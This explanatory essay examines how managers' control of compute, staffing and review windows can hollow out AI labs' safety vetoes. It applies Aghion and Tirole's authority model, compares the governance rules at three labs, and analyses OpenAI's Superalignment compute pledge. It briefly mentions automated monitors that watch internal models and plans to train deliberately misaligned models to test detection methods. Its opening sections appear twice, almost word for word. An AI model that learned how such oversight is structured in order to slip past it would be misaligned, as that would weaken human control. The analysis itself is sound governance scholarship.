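# How control of compute, staffing and launch dates can override an AI lab's safety veto

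## What a safety veto needs in order to work

A safety veto is the formal right of a person, team or committee to stop or delay a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or a model's release to customers on safety grounds. Several leading AI companies have written such rights into their policies since 2023. Drug regulators, banks and aircraft makers have used comparable arrangements for much longer.

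A safety team needs almost no resources to hold a veto, but to use it the team must understand the product, which takes money, people and time that somebody else usually controls. Line management consists of the managers responsible for building and selling the product. Control functions, such as safety review, risk management and internal audit, check their work. Both sit on a reporting line, the chain of managers who set a unit's budget, pay, promotions and priorities. Inside a company, that chain ends with executives who are also responsible for sales.

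Safety reviewers at an AI lab also need compute, the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that companies use to train, test and run models. While a lab is using a chip to test one model for dangerous abilities, it cannot use that chip to train the next. Reviewers depend on the review window too, which is the time between their access to a near-final model and the planned launch. Whoever controls the reviewers' compute and the length of the review window can weaken a veto without changing its wording.

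### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders formally control a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board and then approve whatever the company's divisions propose. They attribute this to unequal information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things.

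Their model has two people, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate), who can carry out one project or none. At least three projects are available, and all look alike at the start. Doing nothing gives both of them zero. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit B, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit b, perhaps a better career or less work. The two favourites may be the same project. A number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests match from her side, so she can expect αB if the agent's favourite goes ahead. A similar number β measures the match from his side. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that neither would pick blindly.

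Events then run in a fixed order. A contract gives one of the two the right to decide. Each privately spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth: the principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise nothing, and the agent does so with probability e. More effort buys a higher probability at a steeply rising cost. The person without the right makes a suggestion, and the person with the right chooses. When the principal holds the right, her expected payoff is

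E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of effort)

The first term covers the cases in which the principal knows the facts, so she picks her own favourite whatever the agent suggests. The second term covers the cases in which only the agent knows them. He suggests his own favourite, and she accepts because αB is better than the zero she would get from refusing and better than a blind pick. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. Nobody has broken a rule or overruled anyone, but they say the agent then has real authority, although he has no formal authority.

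The principal keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, the gain from knowing for herself instead of relying on the agent. Suppose the agent is informed nine times in ten (e = 0.9). If their interests largely coincide (α = 0.8), her own knowledge is worth 28 percent of B. If they mostly conflict (α = 0.2), it is worth 82 percent. So she checks less when she trusts the agent, when the stakes are low, or when checking is harder. Checking is harder for a principal with many subordinates because she must divide her attention among them, which makes her less likely to be informed about any one of them.

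The basic model takes the difficulty of the principal's inquiry as given, but managers elsewhere in an AI company can make a safety reviewer's inquiry harder by withholding compute, staff or early access to the model. The paper's passage on communication helps explain when they might want to. Suppose the agent starts with information that would make the principal's inquiry easier. If she keeps the right to decide, he gains from sharing it only when β, what he can expect from her informed choice, is greater than e, what he can expect from getting his own way. If their interests are far apart, he does better to keep quiet. Withholding compute would work in the same way as withholding information, because both keep the inquiry hard. This comparison extends the model, since Aghion and Tirole were writing about companies in general, not safety reviewers.

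In one version of the theory, the principal can start investigating only after the proposal arrives, and every week of investigation is a week of lost profit. She stops when the expected gain from another week of checking no longer exceeds the profit lost by waiting. If future profits are not discounted, α is one half, and the review has a steady chance of about 10 percent a week of settling the matter, she gives up ten weeks before the product becomes obsolete. A product with a life of 30 weeks then gets up to 20 weeks of review, one with a life of 12 weeks gets up to two, and one with a life of ten weeks or less gets none. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

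In Aghion and Tirole's model, some rubber-stamping helps the firm, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. The best-run firm therefore keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded. That may well be right for ordinary product decisions. The argument applies poorly to safety, because B counts only the principal's own profit, while the damage from a dangerous model would fall largely on outsiders. The paper's evidence is also thin, as Aghion and Tirole acknowledge. They offer anecdotes from business history and say that real authority is hard to measure.

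### An example with 100 launches

Suppose a reviewer has an undisputed right to stop any launch. The company proposes 100 launches, and the reviewer would object to ten of them if fully informed. The reviewer approves a launch whenever there is too little information to object. With enough staff, compute and time to be informed on 80 percent of launches, the reviewer stops eight of the ten. If those resources are cut until the reviewer is informed on only 20 percent, the reviewer stops two, and eight objectionable launches go ahead instead of two.

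Nobody has overruled the reviewer in either case, and the written policy is identical. The under-resourced reviewer's record of 98 approvals and two objections looks more reassuring, and an outsider could mistake it for a sign that the company's products had become safer. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to lack information about good and bad launches. If the riskiest models also take the longest to test, the under-resourced reviewer will probably stop fewer than two launches.

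The number of objections is also a poor guide when it is low. A reviewer who stops nothing may be powerless, or may be so effective that product teams fix or drop bad models before the review begins. Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, since people don't propose what they expect to be rejected.

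### What happens if the review is unfinished

The example depends on the assumption that the company launches by default if the review is unfinished or inconclusive. The company could instead hold the launch in those cases.

The same condition appears in a footnote to the Aghion and Tirole model. In their main set-up, an uninformed principal loses all her power only because she prefers an unvetted proposal to no project at all. They then change the example so that one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, and let the agent supply evidence that she can check. Now she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her that the harmful project is ruled out. Her right to refuse gives him a reason to inform her, even though she starts out knowing no more than before.

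A reviewer's own view of the stakes can produce the same switch. If ten in every 100 launches are bad and the reviewer can't tell which, approving them does more good than harm on average as long as a bad launch does less than nine times as much harm as a good launch does good. Above that ratio, refusing is better. The ratio is presumably far below nine for a new feature in a photo app, but it could be far above nine for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. A written rule can set in advance whether the reviewer should approve or refuse in such cases, whatever the reviewer thinks of the stakes.

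Here are the same 100 launches under both defaults.

| If the review is unfinished | Reviewer informed on | Launched on schedule | Objectionable launches among them | Stopped by the reviewer | Waiting for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80% | 92 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Launch | 20% | 98 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Hold | 80% | 72 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Hold | 20% | 18 | 0 | 2 | 80 |

When the default is to launch, cutting the reviewer's resources raises the number of launches on schedule from 92 to 98. A manager with a sales target therefore gains from the cut, whether or not anyone intends it to undermine safety. When the default is to hold, the same cut lowers that number from 72 to 18, so the manager has a strong reason to ask for more reviewers.

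A hold rule delays launches that nobody would object to, which make up 72 of the 80 in the queue with the starved reviewer. Managers who cannot launch without a finished review can also lower the standard for "finished", argue that a given launch falls outside the rule, look for a more agreeable reviewer, or get the rule changed. I expect all of these where delay is expensive, so a hold default protects a veto only to the extent that someone other than those managers decides what counts as a completed review.

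## What a safety veto needs in order to work

A safety veto is the formal right of a person, team or committee to stop or delay a training run or a release to customers on safety grounds. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Several leading AI companies have written such vetoes into their policies since 2023. Drug regulators, banks and aircraft makers have had similar arrangements for much longer.

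A unit can hold a veto with almost no resources, but it needs to know the product to use it. Gaining that knowledge takes money, people and time, which someone else usually controls. Line management consists of the managers responsible for building and selling the product. A control function, such as safety review, risk management or internal audit, is a unit that checks their work. Both sit on a reporting line, the chain of managers who set a unit's budget, pay, promotions and priorities. Inside a company, that chain ends with executives who also answer for sales.

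Safety reviewers at an AI lab also need compute, the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that companies use to train, test and run models. Chips being used to test one model for dangerous abilities are not available to train the next. Reviewers also need a long enough review window, which is the time between their getting access to a near-final model and its planned launch. Whoever sets the amount of compute or the length of the window can weaken a veto without changing its written terms.

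### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a board of directors, for example, but top executives may dominate the board and then approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole attribute this to unequal information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things.

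The model has two people, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate), who can carry out one project or none. At least three projects are available, and all look alike at the start. If they do nothing, both get zero. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit B, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit b, perhaps a better career or less work. The two favourites may be the same project. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect αB, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests match from her side. A similar number β measures the match from his side. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that neither would pick one at random.

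Events then run in a fixed order. A contract gives one of the two the right to decide. Each privately spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth: the principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise nothing, and the agent does so with probability e. More effort buys a higher probability at a steeply rising cost. The person without the right makes a suggestion, and the person with the right chooses. When the principal holds the right, her expected payoff is

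E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of effort)

The first term covers the cases in which she knows the facts, so she picks her own favourite whatever the agent suggests. The second term covers the cases in which only he knows them. He suggests his own favourite, and she accepts because αB is better than both a blind pick and the zero she would get from refusing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. No one has broken a rule or been overruled, but they say the agent then has real authority although he has no formal authority.

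The principal puts more effort into learning the facts until the burden of a little more equals (1 − αe)B, her gain from knowing them herself instead of relying on the agent. Suppose the agent knows the facts nine times in ten (e = 0.9). If their interests largely coincide (α = 0.8), her own knowledge is worth 28 percent of B. If they mostly conflict (α = 0.2), it is worth 82 percent. So she checks less when she trusts the agent, when the stakes are low, or when checking is hard. Checking is harder for an overloaded principal, who must spread her attention across many subordinates and is therefore less likely to know the facts about any one of them.

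The basic model takes the principal's cost of effort as given, but managers elsewhere in an AI company can raise a safety reviewer's cost by withholding compute, staff or early access to the AI model. The paper's passage on communication suggests when they would want to. If the agent starts with information that would lower the principal's cost of inquiry, and she keeps the right to decide, he gains from sharing it only when β is greater than e, that is, when he can expect more from her informed choice than from getting his own way. If their interests are far apart, he does better to keep quiet. Withholding compute would work in the same way, because it also keeps the cost of inquiry high. This is an extension of the model, since Aghion and Tirole were writing about organisations in general, not safety reviewers.

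In one version of the theory, the principal can start investigating only after the proposal arrives, and every week of investigation is a week of lost profit. She stops when the expected benefit of another week no longer exceeds the profit lost. Suppose future profits are not discounted, α is one half, and the review has a steady chance of about 10 percent a week of settling the matter. Under the formula, she stops ten weeks before the product becomes obsolete. A product with a life of 30 weeks therefore gets up to 20 weeks of review, one with a life of 12 weeks gets up to two, and one with a life of ten weeks or less gets none. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept a document if they wait until it is finished to get involved.

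In Aghion and Tirole's model, some rubber-stamping helps a firm, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. The best-run firm in the model therefore keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded. That may well be right for ordinary product decisions, but it applies poorly to safety, because B includes only the principal's own profit, while the damage from a dangerous model would fall largely on outsiders. Aghion and Tirole also acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They offer anecdotes from business history and say that real authority is hard to measure.

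### An example with 100 launches

Suppose a reviewer has an undisputed right to stop any launch, but approves whenever there is too little information to object. The company proposes 100 launches, and the reviewer would object to ten of them if fully informed. With enough staff, compute and time to be informed on 80 percent of launches, the reviewer stops eight of the ten. If those resources are cut until the reviewer is informed on only 20 percent, the reviewer stops two, and eight objectionable launches go ahead instead of two.

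In both cases, the written policy is the same and nobody has overruled the reviewer. An outsider could mistake the starved reviewer's record of 98 approvals and two objections for a sign that the company's products had become safer. The arithmetic holds only if the reviewer is as likely to lack information about a bad launch as about a good one. If the riskiest models also take the longest to test, the starved reviewer will probably stop fewer than two launches.

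The count of objections can mislead in the other direction too. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, since people do not propose what they expect to be rejected. A reviewer who stops nothing may be powerless, or may be so effective that product teams fix or drop bad models before the review begins.

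### What happens if the review is unfinished

The example depends on the assumption that the company launches by default if the review is unfinished or inconclusive. The default could instead be to hold the launch.

The same condition appears in a footnote to Aghion and Tirole's model. An uninformed principal loses all her power in the model only because she would rather accept an unvetted proposal than have no project. Aghion and Tirole then change the example so that one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, and they let the agent supply evidence that she can check. She can now refuse to approve anything until his evidence rules out the harmful project, which gives him a reason to inform her even though she starts out knowing no more than before.

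A reviewer's view of the stakes can produce the same switch. If ten in every 100 launches are bad, approving blind does more good than harm on average as long as a bad launch does less than nine times as much harm as a good launch does good. Above that ratio, it is better to refuse. The ratio is presumably far below nine for a new feature in a photo app, but it could be far above nine for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. A written rule can decide in advance whether to approve or refuse, whatever the reviewer thinks of the stakes.

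Here are the same 100 launches under both defaults.

| If the review is unfinished | Reviewer informed on | Launched on schedule | Objectionable launches among them | Stopped by the reviewer | Waiting for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80% | 92 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Launch | 20% | 98 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Hold | 80% | 72 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Hold | 20% | 18 | 0 | 2 | 80 |

When the default is to launch, cutting the reviewer's resources raises the number of on-schedule launches from 92 to 98. A manager with a sales target benefits from the cut, whether or not anyone intends to undermine safety. When the default is to hold, the same cut reduces on-schedule launches from 72 to 18, so the manager has good reason to ask for more reviewers.

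A hold rule also delays launches that are unobjectionable. With the starved reviewer, a fully informed reviewer would not object to 72 of the 80 launches in the queue. Managers who cannot launch without a finished review can also lower the standard for "finished", argue that a given launch falls outside the rule, look for a more agreeable reviewer, or get the rule changed. A hold default therefore protects a veto only to the extent that someone outside line management controls what counts as a finished review.

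OpenAI adopted a small hold rule of this kind in August 2026. Automated monitors watch the models it uses internally, and a flagged process stops unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored work. Under this rule, a shortage of staff to investigate alerts would slow the research teams themselves.

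### Who can stop a release at three labs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding on safeguards, the CEO, or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision on whether to launch. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The CEO also appoints the group's members and chair and is responsible for resourcing the framework. The framework does not name the group's members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out when the current version appeared.

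OpenAI's rules only partly make delay the default. The framework bars the release of a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal compliance in California and the European Union, similarly bars deployment when the remaining risk is too high. But leadership judges whether the risk is low enough, and an unfinished review by the advisory group does not by itself hold up a launch.

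The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions on major releases, has a stronger right. It can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). It gained that power in September 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). This is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a veto independent of the CEO. The committee can require reports, but they come from the leadership whose decisions it oversees. The board may also reverse a decision, but reversing a launch is expensive. In the Aghion and Tirole model, a principal who must pay to undo a project steps in only when the loss is large.

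These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing a new version of the framework, eWeek reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* gave the model that rating. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a run even at a considerable loss to itself, but it doesn't show whether anyone below the CEO could have insisted on it. It is also unclear who now does the testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI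 disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment, under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy's governance section has no rule for disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems (marginal risk).

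According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. One remaining commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

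The officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but no amount is specified. Some risk reports also go to outside reviewers, whom Anthropic asks to comment within 30 days. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request such a review and to approve or reject the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a launch, and the launch decision may come before their 30 days are up. The log also records a small example of time pressure. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

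Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the plainest hold rule of the three. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches certain capability levels may go to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For some risks the rule also covers high-risk use inside the company. It does not cover further development, so it gives no veto over training. The framework's one-paragraph governance section names no committee or officer. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Because the decision-maker is unnamed, it is hard to tell whether the hold rule has any force, since the people who decide that a review is complete could also be the people who want the launch.

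None of the three policies sets a minimum amount of compute, staff or time for a model's internal review, though the law may add duties. OpenAI once promised 20 percent of its compute, but for alignment research rather than release reviews. Anthropic comes closest to acknowledging the difficulty. Its policy describes safety work as hard to prioritise and resource because it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and the company hopes that publishing its safety goals will create some pressure to fund them.

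### Four questions for any case

A cut to a safety team's resources may override a veto, or it may be an ordinary budget decision that affects no launch. Four questions help to tell the two apart, whether at an AI lab, a regulator, a bank or an aircraft maker.

1. Who held the formal right to stop the run or the release? A team that could only advise had influence to lose, but no veto.
2. Which resource was short, and who set it? A lack of chips that affects the whole company is different from a decision by line management to give the reviewers fewer of them.
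3. Could the review still change the decision? Findings that arrive after the launch, or so late that nobody can act on them, leave the reviewer in the position of the thesis jury, however good the work.
4. What else explains the facts? The reviewer may have known enough and agreed. A team may have shrunk because its work moved elsewhere. People who resigned in anger and companies defending their reputation also have reasons to tell the story their own way, and often they are the only witnesses.

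## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had at the time to research on controlling future AI systems, led by a new team called Superalignment. It disbanded the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received anything close to that share. The case offers unusual detail on how OpenAI's managers handled a safety team's requests for compute, and outsiders can compare the outcome with the public promise. OpenAI did not override a veto, however, because Superalignment was a research team with no right to stop a training run or a release.

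### The wording of the pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's alignment methods relied on people supervising a system's work, and the company expected those methods to fail for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system much smarter than humans. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years.

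The plan needed a great deal of compute because the team intended to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at the work as a human, and run it on a very large scale. To get there, the team would train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. With few chips, it could run only small experiments along these lines.

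In the opening summary of its announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it repeated the figure, adding "over the next four years", and said the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said the team's work would add to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, disinformation and bias.

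The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. This limit is easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post presented the effort as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. OpenAI also didn't define "secured", which could mean only the chips already running or also include capacity under contract for later delivery. Nor did it commit to an amount for any particular year.

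### Requests and refusals

Most of the public information about the next ten months comes from one article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024). It drew on about six people familiar with the team's work, who stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back the equity of anyone who criticised the company, though Altman said it had never enforced the clause. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether they had grievances of their own. Neither OpenAI nor the two executives accused of refusing the team compute responded to Kahn's request for comment.

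All of these people said that the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said OpenAI gave the team a much smaller allocation from its ordinary compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter, instead of setting the promised amount aside. Researchers who needed more between quarterly meetings could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips beyond the budget, but senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Both presumably oversaw other projects that needed the same chips.

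One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Without a minimum for the quarter or the year, a manager could refuse any request at a quarterly meeting and still say that the company would keep its promise later.

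Despite the shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. According to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn does not name those ideas, so it is hard to judge how much the team lost.

### Sutskever's fall and the end of the team

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said that he never came back to work and played no part in directing the team. They also said that nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

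Five of the sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after the failed firing. A sixth disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be partly right, since a shortage can begin early and then deepen, but they point to different causes. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on one man's standing with his colleagues. If the sixth is right, the team was short even while that man, a cofounder who sat on the board, was leading it, and his loss of standing can explain only part of the shortage. In either case, OpenAI had not reserved the compute in a way that stopped line management from taking it back.

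Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On May 17, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same posts, which CNN (2024) also quoted, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Only Leike described the shortage under his own name at the time, and he was in a position to know. But he gave no figures, and he was explaining why he had quit.

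OpenAI then told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team, which numbered about 25 people, and reassigning them within the company. It later broke up other safety teams. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described their own approach, which Kahn read as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe.

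### How much compute 20 percent was

The pledge is ambiguous enough that the amount of compute promised could differ many times over depending on how it is read. Suppose OpenAI's total capacity was 100 units in the first year and tripled every year after that. Tripling is only an illustration, but *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grows at that rate.

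| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four-year capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole capacity, for comparison | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| A fifth of all compute, old and new | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20 units in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5 units in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
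| 2 units a year, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |

Under the narrowest reading of the promise, OpenAI owed 20 units of compute in total, spread over four years. A casual reader who expected a fifth of all the company's compute would have expected 800 units, 40 times as much. The words "to date" rule out the 800-unit reading, but they don't make clear whether OpenAI owed 20 units in total or 20 units every year.

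Under any of the narrower readings, the pledge quickly becomes a small share of OpenAI's compute. Twenty units is a fifth of the company's capacity in the first year and 0.7 percent in the fourth. Even if OpenAI had delivered nothing before the fourth year, it could then supply all 20 units by devoting its full capacity to alignment research for less than three days.

OpenAI's actual growth was probably faster than in the table. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the company's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by December 2025. That implies roughly 100,000 at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or a little over 1 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. The December 2025 estimate has a range of about 1.3 to 2.2 million, and the capacity OpenAI had secured in July 2023 may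 have been larger or smaller than what it was using at the end of that year. But no plausible correction for these uncertainties would make the pledge a large part of OpenAI's compute in 2026.

The timing of the compute therefore matters as much as the amount. A team with a four-year goal can't do much with chips that arrive in the fourth year, because it needs early experiments to decide what to try on a large scale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a related result using an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that lowers later risk. Under the baseline timing assumptions, a regulator who wants to minimise the total risk of catastrophe moves compute from customers to safety early. If development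 at full speed would carry a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, this early shift cuts it to 14 percent. These percentages depend on assumed inputs, but the case for early work holds whenever safety knowledge accumulates.

Gan also tested the possible objection that a company can't sensibly promise a fixed share before it knows how useful the research will be. Among the fixed-share rules in the model, committing early has little downside unless the safety work also makes models more capable. This exception could matter for Superalignment, since a method for training AI on tasks that people find hard to judge would probably improve the products too.

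According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If this means 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 amount, the team received one or two units in its ten months, where a unit is 1 percent of that amount used for a year. It would have received about four units in that time if 20 units had been spread evenly over four years, and about 17 if it had been given 20 units every year. If the percentage instead refers to a growing total, the team received somewhat more than one or two units, though probably still less than four. Old chips also do less work per hour, so a count of chips would overstate what the team could do with them.

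The figure fits what Kahn's sources said, but it may not be independent of them. The New Yorker drew partly on memos that Sutskever had compiled, and Tech Brew gives no specific source for the percentage. The figure is also close to the schedule of 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth, so it does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge in its narrowest form.

### OpenAI's answer

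On July 22, 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment of 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was devoting to that research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI was still upholding the multi-year promise, NDTV (2024) reported. He added that the company had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated the point on X, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company". In the letter's passage on compute, Kwon did not say how much OpenAI had used so far.

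OpenAI said in its original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so a low share for Superalignment does not in itself breach the promise. Other teams could have been using the rest of the compute to work on the same problem. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to use whatever remains.

The announcement gives much less support to the idea that the pledge covered every kind of safety work. Both times OpenAI mentioned the 20 percent, it tied the compute to aligning superintelligence. It then said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models safe and preventing misuse. If that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge by doing what it was already doing, some of which it needs to do to sell ChatGPT. Kwon's passage on compute did not name any other team that had received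 compute for superintelligence alignment. If Superalignment got one or two of the 20 percentage points, OpenAI has not publicly accounted for the other 18 or 19.

Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date". Anyone who read only the post would think that OpenAI was committing a fifth of its rapidly growing compute to safety, which is the 800-unit reading that the announcement excludes.

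### Whether every team was short

The refusals could have an innocent explanation, since chips were scarce, ChatGPT had many users, and perhaps every research team at OpenAI wanted more compute than it could get. Kahn does not compare Superalignment's refusals with those of other teams. The refusals would be strong evidence that managers gave safety a low priority if they turned down, say, nine in ten flex requests from Superalignment and three in ten from other teams, but weak evidence if they turned down nine in ten from everyone.

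A general shortage of compute can't explain the whole case, because OpenAI had promised alignment research a share. If OpenAI had 100 units and its teams wanted 150, alignment research was still due 20, and the other teams would have had to manage with 80. A reserved share is useful mainly in a shortage. The pledge also applied to compute that OpenAI had already secured, so later demand from customers or other teams did not reduce the amount it had promised.

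OpenAI probably could have reassigned some of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving customers. It puts the research and development compute at about $5 billion, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs behind released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. OpenAI could have given Superalignment more by giving other exploratory projects less, which would have set those projects back but would not have required shutting down ChatGPT. These estimates cover all of 2024, though, and the team existed for less than half of that year.

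The leadership may also have decided that the team's projects were a poor use of chips. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models suggests this, and it could have been an honest research judgment. But that would mean OpenAI had changed its mind about the pledge, and ten weeks after Leike's resignation it told the senators that it had not. A general shortage probably explains why the team had to ask for more compute, but it does not explain why OpenAI never set the promised amount aside.

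### What a reviewer on the same budget would face

A release reviewer who depended on the same quarterly budget would have a timing problem that Superalignment did not. Researchers can plan much of their work months ahead, but a reviewer needs a burst of compute when a near-final model arrives, which may well happen between budget meetings. The reviewer would then have to make something like a flex request, perhaps to managers who are waiting to launch the model. A refusal would slow a researcher's work, but a reviewer facing a fixed launch date would have to give an opinion after fewer tests. If the company launches by default, that reviewer is in the same position as the starved reviewer in the example with 100 launches.

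In other ways the reviewer is better off than the Superalignment team was. Testing one model should take far less compute than a fifth of the company's July 2023 stock, so managers give up less by granting the request. A reviewer who can delay a launch also has bargaining power that Superalignment's leaders lacked, since they could only argue or resign. If Kahn's sources are right, a public promise and a cofounder's backing were not enough to secure compute for a safety team. The case offers little evidence about whether managers would have treated a team with a veto the same way.

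### What labs disclose about safety compute

Outsiders in 2023 could not check how much compute Superalignment received. Labs have published somewhat more since then. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that labs report how they allocate compute and released a snapshot of its own numbers. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, and AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

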